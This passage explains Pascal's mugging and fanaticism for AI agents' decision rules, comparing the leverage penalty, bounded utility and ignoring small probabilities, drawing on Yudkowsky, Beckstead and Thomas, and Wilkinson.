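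In the running example, the penalty lowers the long shot's prior probability to about 10⁻¹⁵. Its expected value is then about 10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ = 1, which is less than 5, so the agent helps the 5 people instead. Naming a larger number doesn't help the mugger, because the penalty lowers the probability by the same factor.

The strongest objection is that the penalty can make an agent immune to evidence. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. When his victim refuses, he tears open the sky and shows himself at the controls of the simulation. The victim still refuses, because no data that a human brain could take in would be strong enough to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. A colleague then finds simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. The victim rejects those too, because they would allow our descendants to create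 a googolplex of people, which would give people alive today too much influence.

Yudkowsky answers that moderately large numbers cause no such trouble. About 10¹¹ people have ever lived, and he supposes they could decide the fate of some 10⁸⁰ future lives. He puts the prior probability of being one of those people at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Only about 226 bits of evidence are needed to overcome that prior, and human eyes send the brain around a million bits a second.

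When the numbers are enormous, evidence can change what the agent does without convincing it that the claim is true. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely with an honest mugger than with a dishonest one, seeing it raises the probability that he is honest from 1/N to a billion divided by N. Paying him is then worth a billion lives in expectation, so the agent pays. In the running example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 would be enough. It would raise the long shot's probability to only 10⁻¹⁴, but the long shot would then score 10 against the sure option's 5.

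Yudkowsky finds this suspicious, though less stupid than ignoring the sky. He would prefer an agent that questions its prior when something so improbable seems to happen, but he admits he can't fully specify how.

The penalty also isn't enough by itself. If every number N the mugger might name has a probability of exactly 1/N, each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, and the sum is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the penalty with the usual one for complexity. He calls the result his best current idea but considers the problem wide open.

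The penalty must also match the utility function. If the designers gave the agent a utility of N² for helping N people, a probability of 1/N would make the expected utility N, and the mugger could again win by naming a larger number.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. An agent that ignores every outcome with a probability below one in a billion gives no weight to the one in 10¹² chance and helps the 5 people.

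But the probability of an outcome depends on how finely the model divides outcomes. Suppose the model distinguishes 10¹² equally likely ways for the 5 people to get help, differing in exact timing and order. Each has a probability of 10⁻¹², so the agent would ignore all of them and assign no value to an action that is certain to succeed. Beckstead and Thomas add that if an outcome can be any real number in a range, each exact value may have a probability of zero.

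They repair the rule by having the agent sort outcomes from worst to best and use the extreme outcomes at either end only to break ties. An outcome is extreme if the total probability of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. The agent now takes the certain success into account and still disregards the long shot, however finely the model divides either one.

The repaired rule gives strange results near the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. Small risks can also add up unnoticed. If a boiler has a one in 10¹⁰ chance of exploding each second, the risk is below the threshold each time the agent decides whether to keep it on for another second, but the boiler has about a 0.3% chance of exploding within a year. Designers would have to apply the rule to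 whole policies instead of single actions, and decide what period to consider.

### Timid or reckless

Beckstead and Thomas show that no method of ranking gambles avoids this kind of trouble. In their example, you are about to die and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on for 50,000 trades.

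1. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each ticket seems better than the one before.
2. If each ticket is better than the one before, the last should be better than the first.
3. The last ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below one in 10²¹. You have exchanged a sure year for almost certain death tonight.

Anyone who accepts the first two steps must accept the third, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Rejecting the first step is timidity, which means that at some point no increase in the reward, however large, can make up for a tiny extra risk. Rejecting the second means ranking the tickets inconsistently, which an agent with a programmed utility function can't do.

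If the agent's utility is the number of years, it makes all 50,000 trades. If its utility stops rising at 1,000 years, the first five tickets have expected utilities of 1, 9.99, 99.8, 997 and 996, so the agent keeps the fourth ticket and refuses 10,000 years at almost the same odds. An agent that disregards extreme outcomes with a probability below one in a billion makes about 20,700 trades. Its chance of winning is then roughly one in a billion, so it still takes a large risk. A leverage penalty makes an agent less likely to believe such an offer, but it doesn't solve the puzzle, where the probabilities are given.

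Beckstead and Thomas think that timidity and recklessness are both hard to accept. Suppose a plan has a 0.1 probability of saving 1,000 lives. It seems clearly better to change the plan so that it saves 10,000 lives, except for a 1% chance of failure in which it saves 999. After a thousand such changes, the plan has a 0.099 probability of saving an astronomical number of lives, and it saves nobody when it fails. A timid agent has to reject at least one of those changes.

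A reckless agent has trouble with the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite. The agent therefore prefers the gamble to any prize it could win from it, and would give back whatever it won for another turn.

A reckless agent would also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff. A civilisation of reckless agents might spend nearly all its resources looking for a way to produce infinite value instead of building a very good society. It would keep looking even as it became more certain that no such way existed, because it would never be completely certain.

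### The defence of following the numbers

Some philosophers accept recklessness, which they often call fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) argues that avoiding it is worse than accepting it. Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper starts with a choice about where to donate £1,500. Giving it for mosquito nets will probably save a life, but giving it to a project to simulate brains indefinitely has a higher expected value, even though such a project is probably physically impossible.

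Wilkinson finds four problems with always preferring the safe option. The agent must turn down trades that look attractive, as the timid agent does with the devil. It must also either treat gambles of the same form differently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. For example, if the limit is 1,000 years, an agent will trade 100 years for 1,000 at slightly worse odds but won't trade 1,000 for 10,000 on the same terms.

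The agent's ranking must also depend on remote events that it can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. If its utility counts every good life ever lived, discoveries about Egyptian lives change how close the world is to the bound, and so can change which charity the agent should support today. Finally, the agent may prefer one gamble while it is uncertain about Egypt, even though it knows it would prefer the other whatever the evidence turned out to be.

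Beckstead and Thomas give the main reply, which is that a reckless agent has trouble with the St Petersburg gamble and the pursuit of infinite payoffs. They grant that our intuitions about very large numbers may be unreliable. This helps Wilkinson answer the complaint that recklessness looks absurd, but it does less to explain why an agent should prefer a gamble to every one of its possible prizes.

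Another reply, the online essay *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, accepts Wilkinson's reasoning about gambles with known probabilities but denies that real agents ever face such gambles. It recommends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It concedes that this doesn't rule out every long shot and that evidence might one day support a claim of vast influence.

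Designers also have a practical reason to bound a machine's utility, even if Wilkinson is right about what is morally best. Anyone who can communicate with a reckless agent can control it by making up a large enough number, and a lie about 10³⁰ lives is as easy to tell as a lie about ten. An agent with a bounded utility will sometimes neglect things that matter, but strangers can't exploit it so easily.

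### Where to make the change

Each of the three remedies belongs in a different part of the agent.

| Remedy | Where designers put it | Score of the long shot | Score of the sure gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,000 | 5 |
| Bound at 1,000 | utility function | 10⁻⁹ | about 5 |
| Leverage penalty | world model | about 1 | 5 |
| Ignoring extremes below one in a billion | rule for choosing | 0 | 5 |

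A bound in a fixed utility function stays in place whatever the agent learns. This makes it reliable against muggers, but if the designers set it too low, no evidence will lead the agent to correct it. A leverage penalty is part of the agent's prior beliefs, so evidence can outweigh it. But the agent uses the same beliefs for everything else, so a penalty that is too strong could lead it to reject sound physical theories.

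The leverage penalty belongs in the world model, and the bound belongs in the utility function. If designers built the penalty into the utility function, by dividing the value of helping N people by N, rescuing 1,000 people for certain would be worth no more than rescuing one. In the model, the penalty sets a prior of one in 1,000, which ordinary evidence can easily overcome, and the rescue counts in full. If designers put the bound in the model, by making the agent certain that it can never affect more than 1,000 people, the agent would disbelieve accurate reports of a larger disaster.

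A bound also has to cover the whole utility function. Suppose designers are unsure whether to use a bound, and give the agent a utility that is 99% bounded and 1% a plain count of the people helped. The bounded part adds almost nothing to the long shot's score, but the count adds 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The sure gain still scores about 5, so the agent takes the long shot. Beckstead and Thomas prove this in general for an agent that handles uncertainty about values by adding up weighted utility functions. If any function in the sum is unbounded, the agent is reckless, however small that function's weight.
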